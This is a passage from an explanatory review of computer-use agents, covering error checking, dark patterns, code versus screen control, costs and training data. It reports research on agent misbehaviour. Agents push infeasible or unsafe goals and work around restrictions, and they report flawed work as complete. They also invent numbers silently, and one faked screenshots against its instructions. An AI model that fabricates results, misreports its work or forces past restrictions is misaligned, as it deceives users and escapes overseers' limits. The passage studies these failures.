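Training a model on too many examples of reflecting on errors can make it perform worse. When Bu and colleagues varied the share of training examples that involved such reflection, the model did best at 10%, scoring 21.4% on OSWorld. At 30% it scored 14.8%, lower than with none. The researchers conclude that too many such examples teach the model to reflect needlessly.

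*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes comparing the screen with the expected result after every action and investigating any mismatch. This would catch a hotel bill entered in the wrong box, but not an amount the agent had misread from the receipt, because the screen would show what the agent expected. The agent has to reopen the receipt to catch that error.

Agents also tend to check the wrong evidence at the end of a task. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports that agents working through the screen often trust what they see and stop without checking that the program saved the change. Models in the office study reported 349 of 400 flawed attempts as complete. In the Windows tasks, Claude sometimes left out the final "Save".

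The timing of a check also matters. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 attempts step by step to find when each mistake became permanent. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the mistake became permanent as soon as the agent acted. Checking afterwards would have been too late, so an agent needs to check most carefully just before it pays, sends or deletes something.

### Blind goal-directedness

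Sometimes an agent should stop. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) use the term *blind goal-directedness* for an agent's tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe, reliable or sensible in context. They presented the study and a test called BLIND-ACT at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

BLIND-ACT has 90 tasks that run on OSWorld's virtual computers. In a third of them, the agent comes across something in a file or on a page that should change what it does. Another third leave out details that the agent shouldn't guess, and the rest have contradictory or impossible goals. One impossible task is to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, before YouTube existed. Agents should have pointed this out, but they kept scrolling in search of the video.

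An AI judge read each agent's reasoning and actions. On average, the nine models showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks, with rates from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. They fully carried out the unwanted action in 41.3% of tasks. Small models did so less often, mainly because they lacked the skill to complete it.

The researchers compared the judge's labels with people's on 48 attempts by GPT-4.1, and 93.75% matched. The judge flagged every case of blind goal-directedness that people identified, but people rejected about one in eleven of the cases it flagged. The average may therefore be slightly too high.

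This rate certainly doesn't apply to everyday work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs to reliably produce the behaviour. No people attempted the tasks, so the study can't show how often a hurried office worker would do the same.

Prompting helped, but its effect varied between models. Telling the agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average to 65.2%. Also telling them to pause and reflect before each step lowered it to 61.4%. The second prompt cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1%, while the rate for one small Qwen model rose slightly.

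Reflection didn't help when the agent failed to act on it. One agent wrote that a file setting was insecure, named a safer one, and then applied the insecure one. Others recognised that a request made no sense but went ahead because the user had asked for it. These agents had already noticed the problem, so a prompt that only helped them notice problems would not have changed the outcome.

The nine models all date from 2025 or earlier, but later models have also kept going when they should have stopped. Snorkel AI and its partners examined 216 attempts at OSWorld 2.0 tasks by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the agents met obstacles, they tended to force the task through. They bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes worked around a restriction on real websites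 instead of stopping. Neither report includes a newer figure that can be compared with the 80.8%.

### When the page is designed to mislead

People also overlook mistakes, click without reading and persist with bad plans. It is hard to judge from the tests so far whether agents are worse, because people didn't attempt the same tasks. Research on *dark patterns* does include people. Dark patterns are page designs that steer users into choices they did not intend, for example by ticking a box for extra insurance in advance.

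*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added nine types of dark pattern to 55 real consumer websites. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The researchers found no detectable overall difference between people and agents. Most participants were young and well educated, and all shopped online every week, so other people might do worse.

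The agents' weaknesses depended partly on how they received the page. The table shows the percentage of dark patterns that people avoided and that Claude Sonnet 4 avoided in each of two harnesses.

| Dark pattern | People | Claude, screenshots only | Claude, screenshots and page elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2 | 65.5 | 93.1 |
| Advertisement disguised as part of the page | 60.0 | 83.9 | 46.7 |
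| Option selected in advance | 44.1 | 18.8 | 33.3 |
| Hidden information | 17.6 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The harness that used page elements drew a box around each one, which made a pop-up's tiny close button easier to find. But its box around a disguised advertisement could leave out the small "Advertisement" label above it. With about 30 attempts behind each figure, no difference between people and agents, or between agents, was statistically significant for any single type of pattern. Still, this explanation about the boxes matches what the researchers found in the traces.

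Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) got a very different result in *DECEPTICON*. In 600 tasks on artificial websites, dark patterns steered six agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, and people in 31%. The researchers had first let an agent try each site and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid, which could have made the test unfair to agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was almost as wide in 100 tasks on copies of real sites, at 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people.

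People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both studies, but GPT-5 fell for 32% in the first and 71% in the second, so the details of the pages and the harness must matter a lot. In *SusBench*, for example, a false claim of popularity might accompany a trial offer that the agent could decline. In *DECEPTICON*, such claims could influence which product the agent chose, and they are harder to ignore when choosing a product is the task.

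Longer reasoning can make an agent easier to mislead. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the share of attempts in which it was misled rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged shoppers to buy a particular one before it sold out. With little reasoning, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different air fryer. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later took it as a sign that the product was good, and bought it.

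Part of the increase may simply be because the agent also completed more tasks and probably reached more of the traps. Adding a warning about dark patterns to the prompt raised the average success of four agents from 23.4% to 42.6%, and a second model that identified the suspicious element on each page raised it to 58.3%.

### Whether human supervision helps

People and agents can fall for the same design for different reasons. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 types of dark pattern. One shop slipped a duplicate item into the cart, and 70% of unaided shoppers noticed and corrected it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed it but proceeded to checkout anyway. People more often failed because they skimmed the page or habitually accepted demands such as creating an account.

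Each participant did half the tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other half. Participants and Operator together avoided dark patterns more often than participants alone for ten of the 16 types, equally often for four and less often for two. For harmful default settings, avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. The participants watched recordings that they could pause or skip, so the study doesn't show how well they would supervise a live agent over a whole working day.

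Some of the improvement came from Operator. Without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, supervisors avoided the pattern 81.8% of the time when the wording was confusing, but only 25.0% of the time when a site falsely implied that they had to register.

Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product Operator had picked, and one said they "did not even see other ones". A supervisor who sees only the agent's choice can stop a bad purchase but is unlikely to notice that the agent passed over a better product.

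## Writing code instead of using the interface

An agent that works through code doesn't have to close pop-ups or hit small buttons, so it avoids many of the failures of screen control. But it can make other mistakes, some of which are harder to notice.

### One column, totalled twice

Suppose an employee asks for the total of 240 expenses in column D of a spreadsheet. An agent using the spreadsheet's interface scrolls to the end of the list, clicks the empty cell D242, types =SUM(D2:D241) and presses Enter. It takes a screenshot to check the result, then saves the file.

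An agent using code writes a few lines of Python that open the file, add up the column, put the total in D242 and save. The model gets back text instead of a screenshot. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that can use either code or the interface. When it uses code, the text consists of the command's output, any error messages and a status showing whether the command ran.

| | By clicks | By code |
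| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model receives | The rows on the screen, with their colours and number formats | Any value in the saved file, but not the look of the page |
| What can break | A click one row too high replaces an expense with the total | Saving the file from a script can drop a chart, and a total written as a plain number won't update later |
| What can go unchecked | Rows off the screen, and whether the file was saved | Whether the total is readable, and whether the open window holds newer entries |

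If one of the expenses is stored as text, the SUM formula skips it without a warning, so the total is too low. A script that tries to add text to a number usually stops with an error, so the agent at least knows something is wrong.

Code works less well when the program on the screen shows a different version of a file from the one on the disk. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 edited a document's file with code and then opened it in LibreOffice Writer, which still showed the old text. The agent concluded its edit had failed, repeated the procedure and overwrote the corrected file with an old version.

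Clicking and scripting are both quick for one spreadsheet column, but the difference grows with repetition. An agent using the interface has to repeat the same clicks on each of fifty sheets, while a script can handle them all in one loop. *HybridCUA* (2026) also lists file handling and text editing as jobs where a short program can replace many clicks.

### How people and agents did the same 16 jobs

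In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (October 2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues compared 48 traces from people with 64 from agents. The 16 tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers estimate that these skills are involved in 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 American occupations that use computers.

The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task and let them use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. All four could click, type, and run programs. The agents date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models.

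A raw log of clicks and key presses says little about how someone works, so the researchers turned each trace into a list of steps with named goals:

1. They merged runs of key presses and scrolls, which cut the average human trace from 5,831 actions to 981.
2. They split the trace wherever the screen changed sharply, as when a person switched from a browser to a code editor.
3. A language model joined neighbouring pieces with the same purpose. For example, widening a column, making the header bold and adding borders became one step, formatting the sheet.
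4. The model named each step's goal and grouped the steps under larger goals.

A model matched the steps in each pair of traces, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand. People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. Some of this agreement comes from the tasks themselves, since anyone has to clean the data before charting it. The same is true of the close match in methods that MAP found.

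The difference appeared in the detailed steps, where the agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote programs but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. People made slides in PowerPoint and processed data in Excel or a programming notebook, while the agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and graphic design. To design a company's web page, one OpenHands agent drew it with a Python image library and the other wrote HTML.

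OpenHands is built mainly for programming, which must have raised that rate. But ChatGPT Agent and Manus are general-purpose products, and they also tended to write code instead of using the interface.

### Faster, cheaper and less reliable

The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. The most worrying failures were invented results. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the file without mentioning this. In another, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. That was mostly harmless because the reports were public, but it could produce the wrong figures if a user's files differed from the public ones.

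Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may encourage an agent to invent results if it rewards the agent for producing a file and doesn't check what the file contains.

The people also did useful things nobody had asked for. Two-thirds of those who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, and none of the agents did.

On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time than people and 96.4% fewer actions. The difference in actions means little, because one agent action could write a whole file while one human action might only type a short phrase. People charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

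These costs include failed attempts but not the time someone needs to find the invented numbers. That time can be considerable. Freelancers who handed a whole task to an AI tool took 17.7% longer than those who used no AI, partly because they had to check and debug the result, though they may also have already been less skilled. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster.

Splitting a task between a person and an agent can keep some of the agent's speed without its errors. Manus failed one data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than the person working alone. This was a single demonstration, so the speedup may differ on other tasks.

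### The same tasks by screen and by command

The freelancers and agents chose their own tools, so that study can't separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the worker. *GUI vs. CLI*, from June 2026, assigned the tools. Its 440 tasks cover 18 desktop programs, and both kinds of agent received the same goals, starting files and final checks. One kind could use only screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. The other could change files only through ready-made commands for each program, such as one that adds a page to a diagram, and could not write its own scripts to edit them.

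The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent passed 48.2%, although it ran on the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% when it used commands.

Most of the gap came from missing commands. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the checked items, and incomplete or faulty commands explained 93.8% of a sample of 80 command failures. When the researchers supplied what was missing, the GPT-5.5 agent rose to 69.3% and overtook the screen agent. They used the checks to find what was missing, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

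The table shows the percentage of tasks passed in five of the 12 kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Commands, GPT-5.5 | Completed commands, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio | 73.5 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| Visual design | 47.1 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Presentations | 78.1 | 46.9 | 65.6 |
| Web | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |

Agents that used commands did better at visual design than agents that used the screen. In one task, the agent had to draw a four-page diagram with named boxes and arrows. Every command agent succeeded because it could create each box directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished. The screen agents did better at adding four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. All of them succeeded, while the command agents all failed because their commands couldn't reliably create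 the labels.

An interface also fills in details that a command agent must supply itself, such as the default name of a new object. Command agents sometimes built the right object with the wrong name or identifier.

The researchers added step-by-step directions, with menu paths and confirmations, to 176 tasks. GPT-5.4 then finished about a fifth faster, but its pass rate barely moved, from 59.7% to 60.2%, as it still had to carry out each step correctly. Knowing which menu to open was therefore not the screen agents' main difficulty.

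### OSWorld without a screen

An agent that can write any code doesn't depend on ready-made commands. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through OSWorld twice, once with screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and once with only code and typed commands. In the second run, the agent received no images and controlled web pages through browser-automation software.

The agent without vision passed 79.1% of the tasks and used 14.3 calls to the model per task, while the agent with vision passed 77.3% and used 29.0. In the spreadsheet program, the agent without vision passed 91.5% with 9.8 calls per task, and the agent with vision passed 89.4% with 30.3. The agent without vision did better even in the image editor GIMP, at 57.7% to 42.3%, but the agent with vision did better in the word processor, at 87.0% to 78.3%.

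An AI judge scored both agents on whether they had done what the user wanted, regardless of method, and the researchers reviewed its verdicts. The scores therefore can't be compared with OSWorld's official ones. The judge may also have been slightly unfair to the agent with vision on impossible tasks, where an agent has to report that the job can't be done.

This result reflects the tasks in OSWorld as much as the agents' behavior. It is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that scripts can replace much of the clicking in many of the benchmark's tasks.

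### Extra steps and long waits in 2025

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) was the first detailed study of agents' speed. Two graduate students worked out the steps a person would need for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. The leading agents of the time took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

The study also scored agents on success and efficiency together. For each completed task, an agent earned

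credit = steps needed / steps taken

A task that needed 5 steps but took 10 earned half a point, and a failed task earned nothing. The open-source Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of tasks but scored 28.2% on this measure. Its score fell to 17.4% when the researchers counted as one step any group of actions that a person could do from a single look at the screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and copying it down the column. In LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, this grouping cut the average number of steps needed from 13.6 to 5.9.

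One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which the researchers estimate would take a typical user less than 30 seconds. When they timed Agent S2 on 37 tasks, planning each step and reviewing the last one took up 75% to 94% of the time, while taking screenshots and clicking took very little. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones because the model had to process a longer history each time.

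These agents are now outdated, but their timings help explain why code is faster. A script that does the work of thirty clicks needs one decision from the model instead of thirty. Harnesses that send several clicks at once get part of this benefit.

### Current times and costs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, gave agents three ways to work: code, the accessibility tree and the screen. Their tool for the tree can wait for a dialog to open and returns a short list of what changed. They then removed one of the three ways at a time. The table shows averages per OSWorld task for the older GPT-5.4.

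| Routes available | Score | Steps | Seconds | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, tree and screen | 65.6% | 28.6 | 351 | $2.52 |
| Code and tree | 66.1% | 32.2 | 352 | $2.45 |
| Code and screen | 62.8% | 33.3 | 402 | $2.82 |

Removing the tree made the score, time and cost somewhat worse, while removing the screen made no clear difference to any of them. Even the fastest version took almost six minutes on average, while the students in the original OSWorld study needed a median of 112 seconds. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but this agent was evidently still slower than a person on short tasks.

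On longer tasks, the comparison favours the agents. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, while a skilled person takes a median of 1.6 hours. The next table uses costs that *Hybrid Computer Use* collected for that benchmark. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the share of tasks completed in full.

| System | Cost per attempt | Completed in full | Cost per completed task |
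| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, standard loop | $28.43 | 31.4% | $90 |
| Claude Opus 5, three routes | $22.67 | 35.2% | $64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard loop | $13.94 | 27.3% | $51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, three routes | $10.03 | 32.4% | $31 |

The choice of model affects the cost at least as much as the route does. With Claude Opus 5 in both cases, adding routes lowered the cost of an attempt by a fifth. It raised the number of completed tasks by only about four out of 108, which could be chance. The last column also leaves out the cost of telling finished tasks from failures, so usable work costs more than it shows.

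Artificial Analysis found a larger saving in office work, but it compared writing code with using only the screen. By contrast, the standard loop on OSWorld 2.0 already let agents take some shortcuts.

### Does code make the interface unnecessary?

*Hybrid Computer Use* argues that copying how people use computers limits agents. People need menus and buttons because they can't read a file's contents directly, but a model can. On this view, making a model find a text field by its position on the screen is wasteful when the program already supplies the field's name and value.

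The OSWorld results support this for ordinary files. An agent without vision did as well as one with vision, using half as many model calls, and GPT-5.4 did not do measurably worse without the screen. The second result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.4 could still use the program's interface in text form, pressing buttons and filling in fields through the accessibility tree.

A newer experiment suggests that using a screen no longer lowers agents' accuracy much. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for four tasks unrelated to office work, such as moving through a 3D scene to a described place. Gemini Flash models did each task with the mouse and keyboard, and again with text commands for the same operations. The scores were within four points of each other, and the models scored higher with the screen on two of the four tasks.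 The researchers expect capable agents to do equally well either way, though not necessarily at the same speed.

Taken with *GUI vs. CLI*, this suggests that the operations available to an agent matter more than whether it clicks. Agents using commands did badly when the commands left out operations that the interface offered, and much better once those operations were available. When both routes offer the same operations, code's remaining advantage is mostly speed and cost.

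Many programs don't give code all the operations their graphical interface offers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a graphical interface gives access to old and proprietary software that other programs have no usable way to connect to. An agent entering an order in a supplier's twenty-year-old stock system may have to use its forms. But what a click does depends on things like which window is active, whereas a command can specify exactly what to change.

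### Work that needs both

Li and colleagues designed WeaveBench's 114 main tasks so that neither writing code nor using the interface would be enough on its own. One task requires the agent to fill in an insurance form spread over nested frames, submit it and check that the price is right. The successful agent read the page's code and calculated the price in advance. The typing tool dropped the Chinese characters in the customer's name, so the agent entered them with a command. It then used the mouse to drag a puzzle piece into place and pass a test meant to keep out bots.

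Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of these tasks when it could use both code and the screen, 3.5% with code alone, and 1.8% with the screen alone. The researchers selected tasks that need both, so the low scores with only one don't show how much real work needs both. Some of the screen-only failures also happened because screenshots filled the model's context before it finished the task.

Writing code makes it easier for an agent to fake results. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to load an astronomical image in the viewer DS9 and take three screenshots. DS9 wouldn't start, so the agent drew similar pictures with a plotting library and saved them under the screenshots' filenames. Its instructions prohibited faked evidence and allowed it to report that it had skipped a step. Faked or otherwise improper shortcuts made up 35.2% of the failures of three leading models. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the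 tasks when a judge examined only the finished files, but 33.3% when the judge also examined the trace and scored more strictly. Fabrication, as in the invented bill figures of 2025, is therefore not limited to older models.

Visual work often requires looking at the result more than clicking. A script can set a slide's fonts and positions exactly, but only a picture of the slide shows that the title runs into the logo. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that works this way, processing files with commands and then checking the final output on the screen. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 each used the screen only for screenshots, and acted through the accessibility tree, in 29% to 31% of the tasks in which they used the screen at all.

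The evidence from office work is also mixed. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) compared versions of one agent that could use code, the screen or both. The paper cautions that its results do not prove that coding agents can replace screen control in general, and lists the choice between code and the screen as an open problem.

Models given the same tools, and the same written advice on when to use each, can choose very differently. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, GPT-5.4 made 80% of its non-code desktop calls through the accessibility tree, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its non-code calls through the screen. *OS-Helix* (2026) reports that giving a code tool to a model trained on screen control doesn't make it choose reliably between code and the screen. The paper's agent trained first on recorded attempts that mixed clicks and code, then practised on working desktops.

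## What computer-use agents are trained on

Many other developers start with a general model that understands images and text but operates a computer badly, then train it on recorded attempts before it practices. What the model learns depends on which parts of people's work the training data includes.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep most details of their training data private. The best-documented examples come from researchers and companies that publish their methods, and the leading agents may be trained on different data.

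### Screenshots with labelled elements

The simplest training example is a screenshot with the position of something on it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GUICrafter*, made such examples without paying anyone to label them. Their software saved pages from popular websites and used the page code to find everything a visitor could click, type in or select. The model then got a generic task, such as clicking any clickable element, and earned a reward for landing near the centre of the closest one:

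reward = exp(−½ [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²])

Here dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, and σx and σy grow with the element's width and height. A click on the exact centre scores 1. A click level with the centre but σx to its left scores about 0.61.

The researchers collected 500,000 web examples and 136,000 from phones, though their main experiments used fewer than 30,000. They left out web pages with pop-ups, and later removed human-labelled examples in which a pop-up covered the page. The web model's training data therefore included few examples of closing pop-ups.

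These examples don't show anyone carrying out a task, so a model learns from them where things are on the screen but not what to do with them. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B hit 87% of the targets in a test of single clicks but completed only 3.9% of OSWorld's tasks.

### Recorded human demonstrations

A demonstration shows a whole task from start to finish. Mind2Web, an early collection of demonstrations from 2023, covered 2,350 website tasks that averaged 7.3 steps. It stored people's actions and the page code, but no video.

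AgentNet, the dataset Wang and colleagues built for *OpenCUA*, has 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. A recording tool ran in the background on the participants' own computers and captured video of the screen, all mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree.

About 630 students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies made the recordings part-time over six months. They chose applications and websites from a list of about 200, and the researchers rejected tasks with fewer than five steps. The recordings cost about $20,000. Adding written reasoning with an AI model brought the total to about $32,000, or roughly $1.40 per task.

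The researchers acknowledge that participants, who were not always experts in the software, may have missed faster keyboard shortcuts or scripts. Participants could review each recording before sending it, and the researchers rejected any that contained private information. These sensible protections probably leave few examples of people paying bills or answering personal messages.

### Cleaning one trace

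A typical AgentNet task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events, too many to train on efficiently, so software merges them by fixed rules. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rules. In one real recording from that paper, someone clicked the Windows search bar, typed "github" and clicked again, which took less than three seconds and produced 17 log entries.

| Time in seconds | Raw log | Cleaned step |
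| --- | --- | --- |
| 27.01–27.11 | Mouse button down and up at (886, 1068) | Click the search bar |
| 27.21 | The search window becomes active | None |
| 28.03–28.72 | Six keys go down and up, making 12 entries | Type "GITHUB" |
| 29.75–29.84 | Mouse button down and up at (1015, 425) | Click at that point |

The raw log shows that the person pressed U four milliseconds before releasing H, and paused for about a second before the last click, probably to read the search results. The cleaned steps omit both details. If the person had mistyped a letter and deleted it, they would include only the corrected text.

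An AI model then adds an explanation to each step. For the typing step, it wrote that the person wanted to find and possibly open the program GitHub Desktop, which is a reasonable guess, though the person never said so. Zhang and colleagues give the finished trace to an agent as guidance while it works. *OpenCUA* instead uses such traces for training, with explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model trained on them learns Claude's account of why people clicked, which may differ from their actual reasons.

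Each action also needs a matching screenshot. A screenshot from the moment of a click would show the pointer already on the button, so the model could learn to look for the pointer instead of the button. *OpenCUA*'s software therefore uses a screenshot from before the pointer started moving. It keeps the start and end of the movement and discards the path.

Suppose someone adding a table to a slide opens the wrong menu, closes it and opens the right one. Claude compares the screens before and after each step and flags the wrong menu as a mistake. Training then skips that step so the model doesn't learn to repeat it. The reasoning for a later step can still mention the mistake and how to correct it. Participants in earlier collections were asked for demonstrations without mistakes, so a model had no corrections to learn from.

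This process removes most of the behaviour that let a website tell students from agents. The traces no longer contain curved pointer paths, typing rhythm, typing mistakes or irregular scrolling. They also don't show how long someone read a page, or which parts they looked at without clicking. A model can still learn which buttons a person chose and the order in which they worked.

### Meta's attempt to record ordinary work

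Paid participants perform tasks for the recording, whereas employees do real work, with its interruptions and habits. *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Meta launched a programme in April 2026 to collect detailed data on such work, with the stated aim of improving its AI systems. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, tracked employees' mouse movements and keystrokes, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026).

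Employees objected on privacy grounds. In early June, Meta let them pause the tracking for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some staff with sensitive work to opt out (HNGN, *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity*, 2026). Later that month, Meta paused all tracking because the programme had made sensitive data visible across the company (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended the programme after staff protests and the internal leak.

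Recordings of ordinary work are valuable for training because they include things nobody would think to demonstrate, which also means they can capture private information. An employee may forget to pause the tracking before opening a private message during a task. AgentNet's participants could at least check a finished recording and decide not to send it.

### Inferring actions from video

Millions of people have published videos of themselves using software, but a video doesn't record which keys they pressed. A model can often work this out from the pictures before and after an action. If a K appears in a text box, for example, someone probably pressed K. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues applied this idea to Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They trained a model on a small set of labelled recordings, used it to label a much larger set of online videos, and trained an agent on the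 result.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did the same with YouTube software tutorials in *VideoAgentTrek*. They started with about 10,000 hours of video and kept 7,377 hours in which a mouse pointer was visible most of the time. Software trained on *OpenCUA*'s recordings to recognise actions extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos without new manual labelling, and GPT-5 added the reasoning.

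The next table shows how well it recognised each kind of action. The first column comes from 23 hours of labelled recordings. The second comes from a human review of 500 actions in tutorials, and covers details such as the position of a click or the text someone typed.

| Action | Actions found | Details judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scroll | 80% | 73.5% |
| Click | 76% | 71.3% |
| Type text | 64% | 67.1% |
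| Drag | 52% | 36.6% |
| Press a single key | 8% | 36.2% |
| All actions | 70% | 65.8% |

Multiplying the two overall figures suggests that fewer than half of real actions reach the training data with the right details, though this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different videos. Single key presses are almost entirely missing, since they often change little on the screen. As a result, the training data will show many menus closing without recording that someone pressed Escape.

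Tutorial videos also probably show less searching and hesitation than ordinary computer work, because the presenter normally knows the steps in advance and can edit out mistakes.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a model that keeps much of what other methods discard. The company first trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of recordings from contractors. It then used that model to label 11 million hours of screen video, and trained FDM-1 on part of that video.

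FDM-1 works at 30 frames per second and predicts individual key presses and small pointer movements. Its developer splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part and sorts each part into one of 49 sizes, with finer distinctions between small movements. The model produces no written reasoning before it acts.

In Standard Intelligence's internal tests, the model learned mouse control better from the automatically labelled video than from the contractors' recordings. It learned typing more slowly from the video, which the company attributes to labelling errors. In a demonstration, FDM-1 shaped a gear in the 3D program Blender. The company gives no score on a public test such as OSWorld, so FDM-1 is hard to compare with other agents on office work. But the model shows that training data can include pointer paths and timing if developers choose to keep them.

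### Imitation and compounding error

Training a model to predict the next action in a demonstration is called behaviour cloning. At each step, the model uses the same inputs as in the control loop and assigns a probability π to the action a_t that the person took. Training tries to reduce

loss = −log π(a_t | o_t, i, h_t)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the person's action a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%. The formula compares the model with one person's choice, so if that person pressed Ctrl+S, a model that assigned more probability to clicking "Save" gets a higher loss, even though both actions would save the file.

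A more serious problem appears when the model starts working alone. The demonstrations cover situations that people got into, but one wrong click can put the model in a situation they don't cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further from what it was trained on.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then causes T wrong steps, one at step 2 causes T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

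εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

If mistakes lead to more mistakes, an agent with an error rate of 1% per step can take up to 2.1 wrong steps in a 20-step task and up to 8.2 in a 40-step task. Otherwise, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4. Doubling the length of a task can therefore roughly quadruple the number of wrong steps.

An agent that notices a wrong click and goes back will do much better than this worst case, but it has to learn to do this. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the model act on its own, having an expert give the right action for each situation it reaches, and adding those answers to the training data. Bu and colleagues similarly trained a model on agents' corrections of their own errors.

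### Traces made by other agents

Agents can also produce demonstrations. Tencent Hy Frontier Team's *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes how this works:

1. The team collects task instructions from sources such as AgentNet, real documents and tasks on which earlier agents got stuck.
2. A language model works out which files and programs each task needs, and writes code to set them up.
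3. An agent attempts the task.
4. An AI judge lists everything the instruction asked for and keeps the attempt only if it finds evidence for every item.

The resulting traces already consist of screenshots, reasoning and actions in the format the new model will use, so their keystrokes don't need to be merged. But they contain another agent's habits. If that agent types out long web addresses or never drags anything, the new model will probably learn to do the same.

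The files used in these tasks also affect how many steps an agent takes. A spreadsheet invented by a language model might have a dozen tidy rows, while a real one has several sheets, merged headings and irrelevant columns. Tencent found that real office files were about six times as large as invented ones. Agents averaged 58.4 steps on tasks with real files and 38.5 on tasks with invented ones.

Some collections mix traces from people and agents. The largest *OpenCUA* model was trained on human recordings and on 8,000 attempts by an agent that used OpenAI's o3 model.

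### Practice with a verifier

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself and learns from the results. A program called a verifier inspects the computer afterwards and gives the attempt a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

For *UI-Mate*, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts. Suppose two attempts at an expense claim succeed in 10 turns each, and two fail after 30 turns each. The baseline is the share of all turns that belong to successful attempts:

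baseline = (10 + 10) / (10 + 10 + 30 + 30) = 0.25

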